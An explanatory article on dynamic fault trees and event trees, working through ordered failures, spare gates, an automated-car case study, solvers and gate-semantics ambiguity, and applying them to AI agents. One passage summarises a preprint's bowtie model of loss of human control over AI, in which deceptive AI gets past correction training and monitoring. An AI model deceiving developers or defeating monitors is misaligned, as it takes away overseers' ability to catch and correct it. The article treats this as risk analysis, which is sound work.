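# Dynamic fault trees and dynamic event trees for AI failures that unfold over time

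## Fault trees, event trees and why the order of failures matters

Dynamic fault trees and dynamic event trees are risk analysis methods for systems in which the order and timing of failures change the result. They extend two older diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree, which record much more about what failed than about when. Order and timing matter for AI agents, which are AI models that act in many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent can make a mistake early and build on it, notice the mistake and undo it, or finish the damage before anyone steps in.

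All of these diagrams belong to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the practice of estimating how likely accident sequences are and how bad their results would be. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), frames PRA as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, from the National Academies, traces these questions to a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. The practice is a little older than that definition, and the NRC counts its Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 as the first full-scope use. For a nuclear plant, the output is typically a frequency, such as the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year.

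### Working backwards and working forwards

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that cause it. The failures that the analyst does not break down further, such as a valve sticking or a person misreading a dial, are called basic events and sit at the bottom of the tree. Gates connect the events. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs does.

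*Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, works through a small tree. Three basic events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 feed an AND gate, which triggers with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012. That gate and a fourth event of probability 0.1 feed an OR gate. The OR gate triggers if at least one input occurs, so its probability is 1 minus the probability that neither does, or 1 − (1 − 0.012)(1 − 0.1) = 0.1108.

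Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if the events are independent. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an extreme case, an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate's output also has probability 0.1, but multiplying gives 0.01.

Analysts also use a fault tree without any numbers, to list its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. A set with one member is a single point of failure. Cut sets do not record the order of failures, so {switch, main supply} and {main supply, switch} are the same set.

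An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts from an initial event and branches on whether each safeguard succeeds. The University of Idaho's *Event trees* recommends the method mainly for accidents that several safeguards are meant to prevent, and the branches can include actions by human operators as well as by machines. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an AI agent starts deleting files it should keep in 1 run out of 100. A monitor raises an alert with probability 0.8. Given an alert, the person on duty stops the agent with probability 0.9. Files are lost if the monitor raises no alert, or if it does but the person fails to stop the agent. These two branches have a combined probability of 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0028 per run.

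Large assessments combine the two diagrams. The event tree lays out the accident sequences, and a fault tree supplies the probability at any branch where no direct data exist. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) stresses that each branch probability must be conditional on everything earlier in the sequence. It also notes that a probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

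A preprint from June 2026 applied this static approach to loss of human control over advanced AI. It used a bowtie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, the unwanted event in the middle and an event tree on the right. Six threats can lead to the event, and each has up to three barriers against it. Deceptive AI, for example, has a probability of 0.2. Its barriers are training the model to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that keep working as models grow. They fail with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so this path contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027. Summing the six paths, with inputs drawn 1,000 times from ranges around their central values, gave a median probability of 12.8% for loss of control by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

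That interval greatly understates the uncertainty. The simulation drew every input independently, so high and low draws largely cancel out, and many of the inputs were inferred for the preprint from reports that don't contain those figures. The calculation includes time only as the 2070 horizon, so the result is the same whether monitoring breaks down a year before a model begins to deceive its developers or a year after they have caught it.

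### Hazard rates and Markov chains

To account for time, an analyst replaces fixed probabilities with rates. The hazard rate is the chance per unit time of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If this rate is a constant λ, the probability of failure by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A part that fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095 of failing within 100 hours. Similarly, an agent with a 0.001 chance of a fatal error at each step, given none so far, has about a 0.095 chance of making one within 100 steps.

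A constant hazard rate means that a component's age doesn't affect how likely it is to fail, which is often false. In the textbook bathtub curve, the rate starts high because of manufacturing defects, levels off, and rises again as parts wear out. According to NASA, the Shuttle's main engines had a flat hazard rate during ascent until the solid rocket boosters separated, while the boosters' rate was closer to a bathtub curve.

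A Markov chain is a model of moves between states in which the next move depends only on the present state. A simple one has two states, working and broken. If a part breaks at a rate of 0.001 per hour and a crew repairs it at 0.1 per hour, then in the long run the part is broken 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, of the time. Because only the present state affects the next move, the state must record anything in the past that still matters. If it matters whether A or B failed first, "A and B have failed" must become two states, one for each order. Defining states this way lets a Markov chain represent order, but it also makes chains large, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts.

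### What a static tree leaves out

NASA's basic example of why the order of failures matters is a system with a main power supply, a standby supply and a switch that connects the standby when the main supply fails. If the switch breaks after connecting the standby, the system keeps running, but if it breaks first, the standby can't take over and the system fails when the main supply does. An AND gate treats both orders the same, whereas a priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in a stated order. The priority-AND gate is one of several gates that turn a static fault tree into a dynamic one.

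Standby parts cause a separate problem, because a spare that is switched off may not age at all until the main part fails. The usual basic events treat every part as aging from the start of the mission, and no combination of AND and OR gates can change that.

A static tree can include repair when each part is repaired independently of the others, but not when one crew must choose which of two broken machines to fix first, or when a repair counts only if it comes before the next failure.

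Static trees also handle elapsed time only partly. An analyst can split "the pump fails" into "the pump fails in the first hour" and "the pump fails in the second hour", but this adds many more basic events and cut sets. The static event tree for the file-deleting agent still gives "the person stops the agent" a probability of 0.9, though the true probability depends on whether the person acts before the deletion finishes. If the deletion takes 40 seconds and the person needs two minutes to read the alert, it is close to zero. In a dynamic event tree, a simulator tracks the timing of both the deletion and the person's response to determine which branch to follow.

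### The switch and the main supply, worked through

Let the switch fail at a constant rate a and the main supply at a constant rate b, independently. The dangerous sequence has happened by time t if the supply failed at some moment u before t and the switch was already dead at u. The supply fails in a short interval du around u with probability b e^(−bu) du. The switch has failed by then with probability 1 − e^(−au). Adding up over every possible u gives

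P = ∫₀ᵗ b e^(−bu) (1 − e^(−au)) du = (1 − e^(−bt)) − b/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)).

P is the chance that the supply fails by time t, minus the chance that it does so while the switch still works.

A Markov chain gives the same formula. In NASA's version, the system starts with everything working, moves at rate a to "switch dead, supply running", and moves from there at rate b to failure. The chance of being in the middle state at time u is e^(−bu) − e^(−(a+b)u). Multiplying this by b and integrating from 0 to t gives the formula above.

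If two parts each have a failure rate of 0.001 per hour on a 100-hour mission, then at = bt = 0.1 and each part fails with probability 0.0952. An AND gate gives 0.0952² = 0.0091. The ordered formula gives 0.0952 − 0.0906 = 0.0045, which is exactly half the AND gate's result before rounding.

The factor of one half arises because two identical, independent parts are equally likely to fail first. With n such parts, all n! possible orders are equally likely, so the probability of one particular order is the AND result divided by n!. The divisor is 6 for three parts and 120 for five, so an analyst who uses a plain AND gate for a five-step sequence with equal rates overstates its probability by a factor of 120.

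NASA gives a/(a+b) as a shortcut for the probability that the switch fails before the main supply. This is correct over an unlimited time, but when the two failure rates differ, it is wrong as a correction factor for a short mission. Suppose at = 0.01 and bt = 0.1. The AND gate gives 0.00095 and the ordered formula gives 0.00047, still about half, because two failures that both happen during a short mission are about equally likely to come in either order. Multiplying the AND result by a/(a+b) = 0.09 would give 0.00009, which is more than five times too low.

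Besides the ordered failure, the whole system goes down if the main supply fails and then the standby does. If all three parts fail at a rate of 0.001 per hour and the standby ages only when in use, NASA's Markov chain gives a failure probability of 0.0091 over 100 hours. A static tree with the same rates joins "main supply fails" and "standby or switch fails" with an AND gate. It gives 0.0173, nearly double, because it ignores order and dormancy.

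### When the static answer is not the safe one

In this example the static tree errs on the safe side because replacing a priority-AND gate with an AND gate adds harmless sequences to the count and removes none. If the rest of the tree is right, a system that passes the static test would also pass the dynamic one. Walker and Papadopoulos (2007), in *Qualitative Temporal Analysis*, report that several software tools made this replacement silently, and that people often defend it as merely conservative. They dispute this using the example of a system with one main part and two standbys.

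Part A does the work, with B and C as idle spares. One sensor starts B when A's output stops, and a second starts C when B's output stops. Among the cut sets in the static analysis is the failure of all three parts. But if B fails first, while idle, and A then fails, the first sensor tries to start B and gets no output. The second sensor responds only when B's output stops, and B never produced any, so C stays off. Two failures have brought down a system that, according to the static tree, can survive the loss of any two of the three parts. With the numbers used above, and B ageing at the full rate while idle, the sequence "B, then A" has probability 0.0045. The static figure, for the cut set of all three, is 0.0009, which is too low by a factor of five.

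The error here came from leaving the dangerous sequence out of the tree, not from swapping the gates. An analyst who never asks about order has no reason to include that sequence. For AI, this seems to me the more worrying kind of error, because nobody has decades of incident records to check a list of dangerous sequences against.

Dependence between failures can also make the static answer too low. NASA warns of "wildly optimistic results" when analysts treat redundant parts as independent. If 5% of each part's failure rate comes from a cause that disables both parts of a redundant pair, such as a shared manufacturing defect, the chance of losing both within 100 hours rises from 0.0091 to 0.0132. The effect could be larger in the AI bowtie. If one weakness defeated all three barriers against deception whenever the strongest of them failed, that path would contribute 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 instead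 of 0.027.

Redundancy can also fail because the system mishandles the first fault. NASA describes computers in which an undetected error spreads through later calculations, or in which the recovery procedure disables the wrong component. In both cases the system fails with its spares intact, so a fault tree that includes only exhausted spares leaves out these failures.

Finally, rounding every failure rate up is no longer a reliable precaution when order matters. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that raising the failure rate of the last input to a priority-AND gate can make the gate less likely to fail. If the switch stays at at = 0.1 and the main supply worsens from bt = 1 to bt = 10, the ordered probability falls from 0.0256 to 0.0099, because the supply then usually fails while the switch still works. The system as a whole is no better off, since it relies on its standby sooner.

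Whether dynamic trees can do better for AI agents depends on several questions, and the engineering cases bear on them as much as the AI ones:

- Can a tree represent a long trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run, before the number of states becomes unmanageable?
- Can it represent compounding errors, where one mistake raises the hazard rate of the next?
- Can it represent recovery, by the agent itself or by people, including recovery that comes too late?
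- Can it represent the race between an AI failure and the people trying to stop it, and where would the times for each side come from?
- When the dynamic model gives a different number from the static one, is the difference large enough to change a decision?

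## An automated car with a fallback path: dynamic gates and how they are computed

Dynamic fault trees were first developed to predict how often computers with built-in spares fail, including those in a fighter aircraft's avionics. A Markov chain could represent the order of failures and the use of spares, but writing one by hand was tedious and error-prone for all but the simplest systems. In *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1992) therefore let the engineer draw a fault tree with a few extra gates and used a program called HARP to convert it into a Markov chain. The priority-AND gate dates from the 1970s, while Dugan and her co-authors introduced the gates for spares, dependencies and enforced sequences.

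A fault tree for an automated car needs all of these gates. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, a joint study by BMW and RWTH Aachen University, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of keeping such a car safe when a computer fails. The designs resemble real ones, but Ghadhab and colleagues warn that neither the designs nor the failure rates describe an actual BMW system.

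### Three safety concepts

The car's guidance system has three blocks. Environment perception merges data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a model of the driving situation. Trajectory planning uses that model to choose a path, and actuator management makes the powertrain, brakes and other actuators follow it. Since the driver may not be paying attention, the car has to keep driving safely for a while after something breaks, for example 10 seconds, instead of shutting down. Engineers call such a system fail-operational.

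The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, grades functions by how much protection they need, from QM (no special measures) through A, B and C to D. Vehicle guidance falls under level D, which allows at most 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. The study considers three designs:

- Triple redundancy runs three copies of the guidance function, and a voter discards the output of any single copy that goes wrong.
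- The second design pairs a nominal path, which plans the full trajectory including comfort functions, with a simpler level-D safety path. Both run all the time. A checking block hands control to the safety path if the nominal trajectory leaves the range that the safety path considers safe.
- The third design has a main path that detects its own hardware failures and reports them to a switch. The switch then starts a fallback path, which has been off until that moment.

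After a handover in the second or third design, the car is "degraded": it still drives safely, but with reduced functions.

### Three layers

The top event of the tree is a safety-critical failure of the guidance system. The system layer uses an OR gate because the car fails if it loses the ability to perform even one task, such as planning. A task fails only when every block that could perform it has failed, so it is modeled with an AND gate, or with a spare gate if one of the blocks is a standby.

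In the block layer, a block can fail because of a fault inside it, a failure of the computer it runs on, or wrong input from another block. The hardware layer describes how the computers and the data buses between them fail. Hardware manufacturers usually supply this layer.

A program joins the layers according to which block runs on which computer. When engineers move a block to a different computer, the program produces a new tree within milliseconds, so they can try many arrangements.

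### The gates the car needs

The switch in the third design needs a priority-AND gate for the same reason the switch in NASA's power supply does. The gate's left input is "the switching mechanism fails" and its right input is "the main path fails".

The fallback path needs a spare gate, which starts its inputs one at a time from left to right and fails when none is left. Dugan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of spare. A hot spare fails at the same rate whether or not it is in use, a cold spare cannot fail until it is in use, and a warm spare lies in between. An illustrative calculation shows the difference. Take two parts with a failure rate λ and a mission of length t, with λt = 0.1. If the second part is a hot spare, both fail with probability 0.0091, as under an AND gate. If it is cold, its clock starts only when the first part fails, so the system fails if two failures in succession,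 each at rate λ, fit into the mission. The probability of that is

1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt) = 0.0047.

A warm spare that fails at half the normal rate while idle gives 0.0069.

A functional dependency has a trigger and one or more dependent events, which fail as soon as the trigger does. The car's fault trees use many of them. When a computer fails, so does every block running on it, and when a block or a bus fails, the next block gets wrong input. In a static tree, an engineer could express the same dependency with OR gates, but Ghadhab and colleagues note that no combination of other gates can replace a functional dependency in a dynamic tree. Functional dependencies also let them model feedback loops, in which two blocks feed each other, without creating a cycle in the tree.

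Such dependencies can undo the benefit of spares. Dugan and colleagues compared two layouts of a parallel computer with 16 processors spread over four network elements. A processor is lost if its network element fails. Twelve processors form four groups of three, and the other four are spares. Putting all four spares on one network element made the computer at least five times less likely to fail than giving each element its own spare. With one spare per element, two network element failures were enough to make the computer fail.

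The fallback path also needs an activation dependency, which turns on the path's computer when its block starts. This is because the path's spare gate is in the system layer while its computer is in the hardware layer, and the functional dependency between them only carries failures from the computer up to the block. Without the activation dependency, the computer would stay off in the model after the fallback path started, so it could not fail at its normal rate.

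The last gate is the sequence enforcer, which only restricts the order in which failures can happen and doesn't pass them on. The car's fault tree needs it to model the safety mechanisms that catch hardware faults. Each mechanism covers most but not all faults. An uncovered fault causes an error immediately, while a covered fault causes one only if the mechanism has already failed.

A priority-AND gate would give wrong results here because each basic event in these trees can happen only once. If a covered fault occurs while the safety mechanism is still working, the events have come in the harmless order and the gate can never fail. In the model, the computer is then immune to covered faults, whereas a real computer can have another one after its safety mechanism breaks. The sequence enforcer avoids this problem by preventing the covered fault from occurring in the model until the mechanism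 has failed. Earlier faults can be left out because the mechanism caught them and they did no harm.

The choice changes the result noticeably. In the study's example, the mechanism fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and transient faults occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour, of which a level-D mechanism covers 99%. Over 10,000 hours the two rates multiplied by time are 0.1 and 0.99. The sequence enforcer gives a probability of

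1 − (0.99e^(−0.1) − 0.1e^(−0.99))/(0.99 − 0.1) = 0.035

that a covered transient fault causes an error, while the ordered formula for a priority-AND gate gives only 0.026.

Not all programs interpret these gates the same way. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a tool that converts trees combining component failures and attacks into dynamic fault trees, and warns that these come in dialects with subtly different meanings.

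### From tree to Markov chain

Ghadhab and colleagues solve their trees with Storm, which Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*. A probabilistic model checker takes a model and a question, such as "what is the probability of reaching a failed state within 10,000 hours?", and calculates the answer from the model's states instead of sampling random runs. Storm has been open source since 2017. Storm's *DFTs for vehicle guidance systems* provides files for the car study's eight trees and commands for solving them.

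Storm first simplifies the tree, for example by merging OR gates stacked on top of one another, which can make the analysis much faster. *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving and Model Checking* (Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues, 2017) used a theorem prover to confirm that simplified versions of five trees were equivalent to the originals. Storm needed up to six times fewer states for the simplified trees and solved them up to 133,000 times faster.

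Next, Storm builds the Markov chain. It starts from the state in which every part works, adds a new state for each basic event that could happen next, and repeats this from each new state. A state records which parts have failed, the order in which they failed where it matters, and which spares are in use. The rate of each transition is the failure rate of the part that fails. Storm then computes the probability of reaching a failed state by a given time.

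Building the chain takes the most computation. Ten basic events have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of working and failed parts, or 9,864,101 possible sequences if the full order of failures matters. The tree for the main and fallback paths has 57 basic events, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ combinations, but Storm reduces it to a chain of 385 states.

That reduction comes partly from leaving out failures that can no longer affect the result and partly from symmetry. For instance, the car has four sensors and needs any two of them. If the sensors are interchangeable, only the number of failed sensors matters, so 16 combinations reduce to four states: none, one, two, or at least three failed. Transient faults, which vanish after a restart, need no states of their own because the study assumes that they either cause a failure at once or leave the car unchanged.

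Even with these savings, larger trees can produce far larger chains. The study's two largest trees, with 96 and 114 basic events, produce chains of 109,369 and 5,179,105 states, so 18 more events multiply the number of states by 47. On an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory, Storm took 12 seconds to build the first chain and 34 minutes to build the second. The six smaller chains took about half a second or less each.

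The method also requires constant failure rates, so modeling an agent that makes errors more often as its task continues would require extra states to track its progress.

### Dividing the tree

Often only part of a tree is dynamic. In *BDDs Strike Back*, Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) revived a method from the 1990s that solves the dynamic parts separately. Their program finds subtrees that contain dynamic gates and share no events with the rest of the tree. It converts each subtree into a small Markov chain and calculates its failure probability. It then replaces the subtree with a single basic event that has that probability, which leaves a static tree.

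The program then converts the static tree into a binary decision diagram, which asks about one basic event at a time and merges branches that lead to the same remaining question. If an event has probability p, then

P(tree fails) = p × P(tree fails if the event happens) + (1 − p) × P(tree fails if it does not).

An illustrative system fails if module S fails, or if part B fails together with either part A or module H. S is the pair with a cold spare from the earlier calculation, with failure probability 0.0047. H is a two-input priority-AND gate, with failure probability 0.0045, and A and B each fail with probability 0.0952. If S works, the system fails only if B fails and A or H fails as well. The probability that A or H fails is 1 − 0.9048 × 0.9955 = 0.0993, so the system's total failure probability is 0.0047 + 0.9953 × 0.0952 × 0.0993 = 0.0141. The diagram doesn't include order or timing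 because the two Markov chains already account for both.

Basgöze and colleagues tested the method on 124 dynamic trees, including slightly modified versions of the eight car trees. It solved nearly all of them within a second and was often several orders of magnitude faster than using a single large Markov chain. However, it gives only probabilities of failure by a chosen time, because average times to failure don't combine in this way. It also depends on finding independent subtrees. At least one of the car trees was a single dynamic module from top to bottom, so it couldn't be divided. An AI agent whose every step depends on the record of all its earlier steps would probably pose a similar problem.

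### Stopping early with bounds

Another way to save work is to build only part of the chain and calculate bounds on the probability of failure. The program calculates the lower bound as if the system never fails once it enters an unexplored state, and the upper bound as if it fails at once. The true probability lies between the two, and exploring more states narrows the gap.

Dugan and colleagues did this in 1992. For the better layout of their parallel computer, the upper bound was six times the lower bound when they considered at most two component failures. Allowing a third failure brought the bounds within 0.3% of each other, but it increased the number of states from 123 to 961 and the running time from 99 seconds to 44 minutes.

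Storm explores the most relevant states first instead of all combinations up to a fixed number of failures. For the car tree with 5.2 million states, it calculated the failure probability to within 1% in 12 seconds, after exploring only 206,410 states. The error has a guaranteed limit, an advantage over simulation. ISO 26262 requires figures that are verifiable and precise enough to distinguish one architecture from another.

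### Simulating rare failures

Simulation doesn't need to store the states at all. Porotsky (2016), in *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees*, draws a random failure time for every basic event and works out when the top event occurs. Each gate has a simple rule. If two inputs fail at times x and y, then:

- an OR gate fails at the earlier of the two times;
- an AND gate fails at the later one;
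- a priority-AND gate fails at y if x comes no later than y, and otherwise never;
- a sequence enforcer gives x + y, because the second clock starts when the first stops.

In a spare gate, the main part fails at time x. The spare would last for time y in full use, but ages at a fraction a of the normal speed while idle. If y is less than ax, the spare has already failed when the main part fails, so the gate fails at x. Otherwise, the gate fails at (1 − a)x + y. With a cold spare (a = 0), this is x + y. With a hot spare (a = 1), the gate fails at the later of x and y, as an AND gate would.

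The share of runs in which the top event occurs before the mission ends estimates the failure probability. This method works for any distribution of failure times, not just constant rates, and can be extended to include repair. But it becomes impractical when failures are rare. In *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019) calculate that estimating the probability p of an event to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384/p runs. If p is 10⁻⁸, that is about 38 billion.

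One of two standard remedies is importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 80 flips on average. If we replace it with one that lands heads once in 8, we can expect 125 heads in 1,000 flips. Counting each as a tenth of a head gives 12.5, and 12.5/1,000 is 1/80. The estimate has the right average and varies less from one set of flips to the next than it would with the original coin.

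Importance splitting copies the promising runs without changing the probabilities. To estimate the chance of at least three heads in eight flips, a program might make seven copies of any run that starts with heads and let each continue independently. If one of the copies gets three heads, the program counts it as 1/7 of a success. A copy that gets a second head can be split again.

Deciding which runs are promising usually takes an expert, but Budde and colleagues derive the decision from the fault tree. Each new failure under an AND gate brings a run closer to the top event, but under a priority-AND gate, a failure of the right-hand input takes the run further away if the left-hand input still works.

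Both remedies can save a great deal of computation. In Porotsky's example, which has four basic events, importance sampling estimated a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ from 100,000 runs, while a billion ordinary runs produced no failures. *The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator*, by Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga, presents a program for estimating probabilities below 10⁻³⁰. Estimates this small are much more accurate for the model than for any real machine, because an event missing from the tree could easily be a billion times more probable.

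### Which car is safest?

Ghadhab and colleagues assume that each main computer has permanent faults at 10⁻⁵ per hour and transient ones at 10⁻⁴ per hour. Sensors, actuators and smaller control units fail at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Safety mechanisms cover 99% of faults at level D, 90% at level B and 60% at level QM. An encoded computer, which runs extra checks on its own calculations, catches 99.9% of faults but has ten times as many. The table gives results for six of their eight scenarios over a lifetime of 10,000 operating hours.

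| Design | Basic events | States | Chance of system failure | Chance of losing full function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy, three computers | 76 | 5,377 | 0.016 | – |
| Nominal and safety path, three computers | 70 | 5,953 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| Nominal and safety path, two computers, one of them encoded | 57 | 1,153 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Main path and cold fallback, two computers, one of them encoded | 57 | 385 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
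| Nominal and safety path, one shared computer | 58 | 193 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Nominal and safety path, eight computers, more sensors and actuators | 114 | 5,179,105 | 0.017 | 0.098 |

The worst design puts both paths on one computer. When that computer fails, the functional dependencies make both paths fail at the same time, and the car never reaches a degraded state in which it could keep driving.

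Triple redundancy does worse than the design with nominal and safety paths, although both use three computers. Triple redundancy fails when two of its three copies fail. The other design runs the safety path on two of its computers, and the car can still plan until all three fail. The gap looks larger when measured by average time to failure, which is 86,000 hours for triple redundancy and 340,000 hours for the other design.

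The two best designs both fail with probability 0.010, and much of that comes from the actuators. The car needs all four, and their combined failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour adds about 0.004 over 10,000 hours, however the computers are arranged. The last row of the table is consistent with this. That car has eight main computers but needs all seven of its actuators, and it fails more often than the car with three computers and four actuators. The actuators' contribution would also explain why better fault coverage hardly helped the design with the cold fallback.

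In the study, the failure rate of the actuators alone is 40 times the 10⁻⁸ per hour that level D allows for residual hardware failures. This suggests that the study is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying them, though the rates are made up and the result is not a finding about real cars.

The fallback design is much less likely to lose full function, with a probability of 0.016 compared with 0.052 for the design with nominal and safety paths. At the example rates, the nominal path's QM-level mechanism misses 40% of faults, so permanent faults get through at 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or with a probability of about 0.04 over the car's lifetime. The fallback design's main path has a level-D mechanism, so uncovered permanent faults add only 0.001, and the sequence "mechanism fails, then a covered fault occurs" adds another 0.005. The remaining 0.010 in each design is the chance that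 the whole system fails.

### Time spent in a degraded state

The study uses its Markov chains to calculate properties of degraded cars that mostly cannot be calculated from a static tree. One is the expected time from degradation to failure, weighted by the probability that the car degrades at all. This is about 230,000 hours with the nominal and safety paths on three computers. It drops to 21,000 hours if the safety path runs on a single encoded computer, although the overall failure probability rises only from 0.010 to 0.012.

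Ghadhab and colleagues also calculate the failure probability if a degraded car must stop within an hour. The limit makes no visible difference for the two best designs, whose failure probability stays at 0.010. This is because nearly all failures happen without a degraded state first. Similarly, a rule that stops an AI agent soon after its first warning sign would prevent few harmful actions if most came without one.

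The study's main argument for dynamic trees is that they can answer such questions. The study doesn't show that a static tree would have led BMW to choose a different design.

In these trees, a spare starts the moment the part before it fails, so the handover takes no time. Dugan and colleagues did include the length of a recovery. In their parallel computer, recovering from a transient processor fault took 3.6 seconds on average, and a second fault during any recovery brought the whole machine down. With hot spares in the better layout, these second faults accounted for about three quarters of the total failure probability on a 10-hour mission, more than running out of processors or network elements. The 1992 method handled them with a separate model of fault recovery, which HARP added to the Markov chain.

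### Faults in software that works as designed

The car study's numbers all concern hardware. Ghadhab and colleagues assume that the blocks are free of systematic faults, which are design errors that recur under the same conditions. If the perception software mistakes a pale lorry for open sky while running on a healthy computer, no basic event in the tree has occurred.

The trees can include such mistakes, because each block can have an internal fault. Finding a rate for them is much harder, because a perception error depends on what the car meets on the road and not just on how long the computer has been running. Perception errors would also break the assumption that copies fail independently. Three copies of the same software, given the same sensor data, would probably make the same mistake, and the voter would then accept it. A safety path with simpler, separately written software might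 catch the error, but only if the sensors that both paths share had picked up the lorry.

These failures would matter most for an AI agent. Its servers may well be reliable while the model running on them misreads an instruction or deletes the wrong file. An engineer could draw the agent's monitor as a safety path and its human supervisor as a cold spare, but most of the basic events would be the kind that the car study sets to zero.

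## One small tree with several meanings: ambiguity in dynamic gates

Two programs can solve the same dynamic fault tree correctly, each by its own rules, and get different failure probabilities. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2018) explain this in *One Net Fits All* with a tree that has two parts, A and B, and two gates. Gate X is an OR gate with inputs A and B. The top event, Z, is a priority-AND gate with X on the left and B on the right, so Z fails only if X fails first and then B.

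If A fails first, there is no disagreement, because A causes X to fail and Z then fails when B does. But if B fails first, its failure reaches Z both directly and through X, and the result depends on which route the program follows first.

- If B's failure goes to X first, X fails. Z then has two failed inputs, treats them as having failed at the same time, and fails.
- If B's failure goes to Z first, Z's right input has failed while its left input still works. That is the wrong order, so Z can never fail. X fails next, but this no longer matters.

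No time passes in the model between these steps, so the failure times of A and B can't settle the matter.

In his slides for a 2023 conference, Katoen (2023), in *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis*, gives A a failure rate of 0.1 and B a rate of 0.5. For the probability that Z fails within one unit of time, Storm returns 0.3935 and another program, DFTCalc, returns 0.0175. Both figures are easy to check by hand. If Z fails whenever B does, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.3935. If Z fails only when A fails before B, the formula for the switch and the main supply applies, with A as the switch:

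0.3935 − (0.5/0.6)(1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.0175.

The first answer is more than 22 times the second. According to *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, a page on Junges's website, such quirks arise because researchers developed and defined each gate separately.

### Where the published rules differ

One way programs differ is in how they treat simultaneous failures. An inclusive priority-AND gate (written ≤) also fails when both inputs fail at the same time, while an exclusive one (written <) requires the left input to fail strictly first. Katoen attributes the gap between the two programs' results to the order of propagation, but DFTCalc also uses the exclusive gate, and that alone would give 0.0175. When B causes X to fail, X can't have failed strictly before B, whichever route the failure takes.

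The order of propagation is a separate choice. Storm works from the bottom up, so it evaluates a gate only after evaluating all its inputs. The rules behind DFTCalc allow any order.

Programs also differ in when functional dependencies take effect. Suppose Z is an inclusive priority-AND gate with A on the left and B on the right, and a functional dependency makes A fail whenever B does. If B fails first and the program applies the dependency before it evaluates the gate, A and B count as failing together and Z fails. If the program evaluates the gate first, Z can never fail. Galileo, an older program, applies dependencies first and Storm applies them last. With the same failure rates as before, Galileo's rules give 0.3935 for this tree and Storm's give 0.0175. The two programs agree on the first tree, so agreement on one test doesn't show that they use the same rules.

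A spare gate can have different meanings depending on when it claims a standby part. Junges and colleagues describe a communication system with a main radio and a backup. Each radio has its own power adaptor, and either can use one shared battery. Suppose the backup's adaptor fails while the backup is idle. Under early claiming, the backup reserves the battery at once, and the main radio can no longer use it. Under late claiming, the backup reserves the battery only after the main radio has failed and the backup has started.

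This can decide whether the system survives. Suppose the backup radio's antenna fails next, followed by the main radio's adaptor. Under early claiming, the battery is still reserved for the failed backup radio, so the system fails. Under late claiming, the main radio takes the battery and keeps working.

Finally, two spare gates may need the same spare at the same instant. Suppose one failure disables the main parts of spare gates S1 and S2, which share a single spare, and Z fails only if S1 fails before S2. If S2 gets the spare, S1 fails at once, and Z fails when the spare does. If S1 gets it, S2 fails first and Z never fails. If the spare has, say, a 0.2 probability of failing during the rest of the mission, Z's failure probability is 0.2 when S2 gets the spare and zero when S1 does.

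Some programs settle such a race at random, which gives 0.1. Others leave the outcome unspecified and report a range, here from 0 to 0.2. The tree then no longer translates into an ordinary Markov chain, which needs a probability for every transition. *A Rigorous, Compositional, and Extensible Framework for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga, 2010) gave this as a reason for using a different kind of model.

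Junges and colleagues compared five sets of rules, including an earlier translation into Petri nets and their own proposal. The table is current as of 2018, and the programs may have changed since.

| Choice | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm | Earlier Petri net | 2018 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority gates | Inclusive | Exclusive | Inclusive | Exclusive | Both available |
| Order of propagation | Bottom-up | Any order | Bottom-up | Any order | Bottom-up |
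| Functional dependencies | First | Interleaved with gates | Last | Interleaved with gates | First |
| Spare gates inside spare gates | Not supported | Late claiming | Early claiming | Not supported | Early claiming |
| Ties | Random, equal chances | Open everywhere | Open for dependencies | Random, equal chances | Open for priority-AND and spare gates |

In many trees these choices don't affect the usual results, because every way of settling a tie gives the same probability. However, Junges and colleagues say the structures in their small examples also occur in industrial case studies.

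### One Petri net for all the readings

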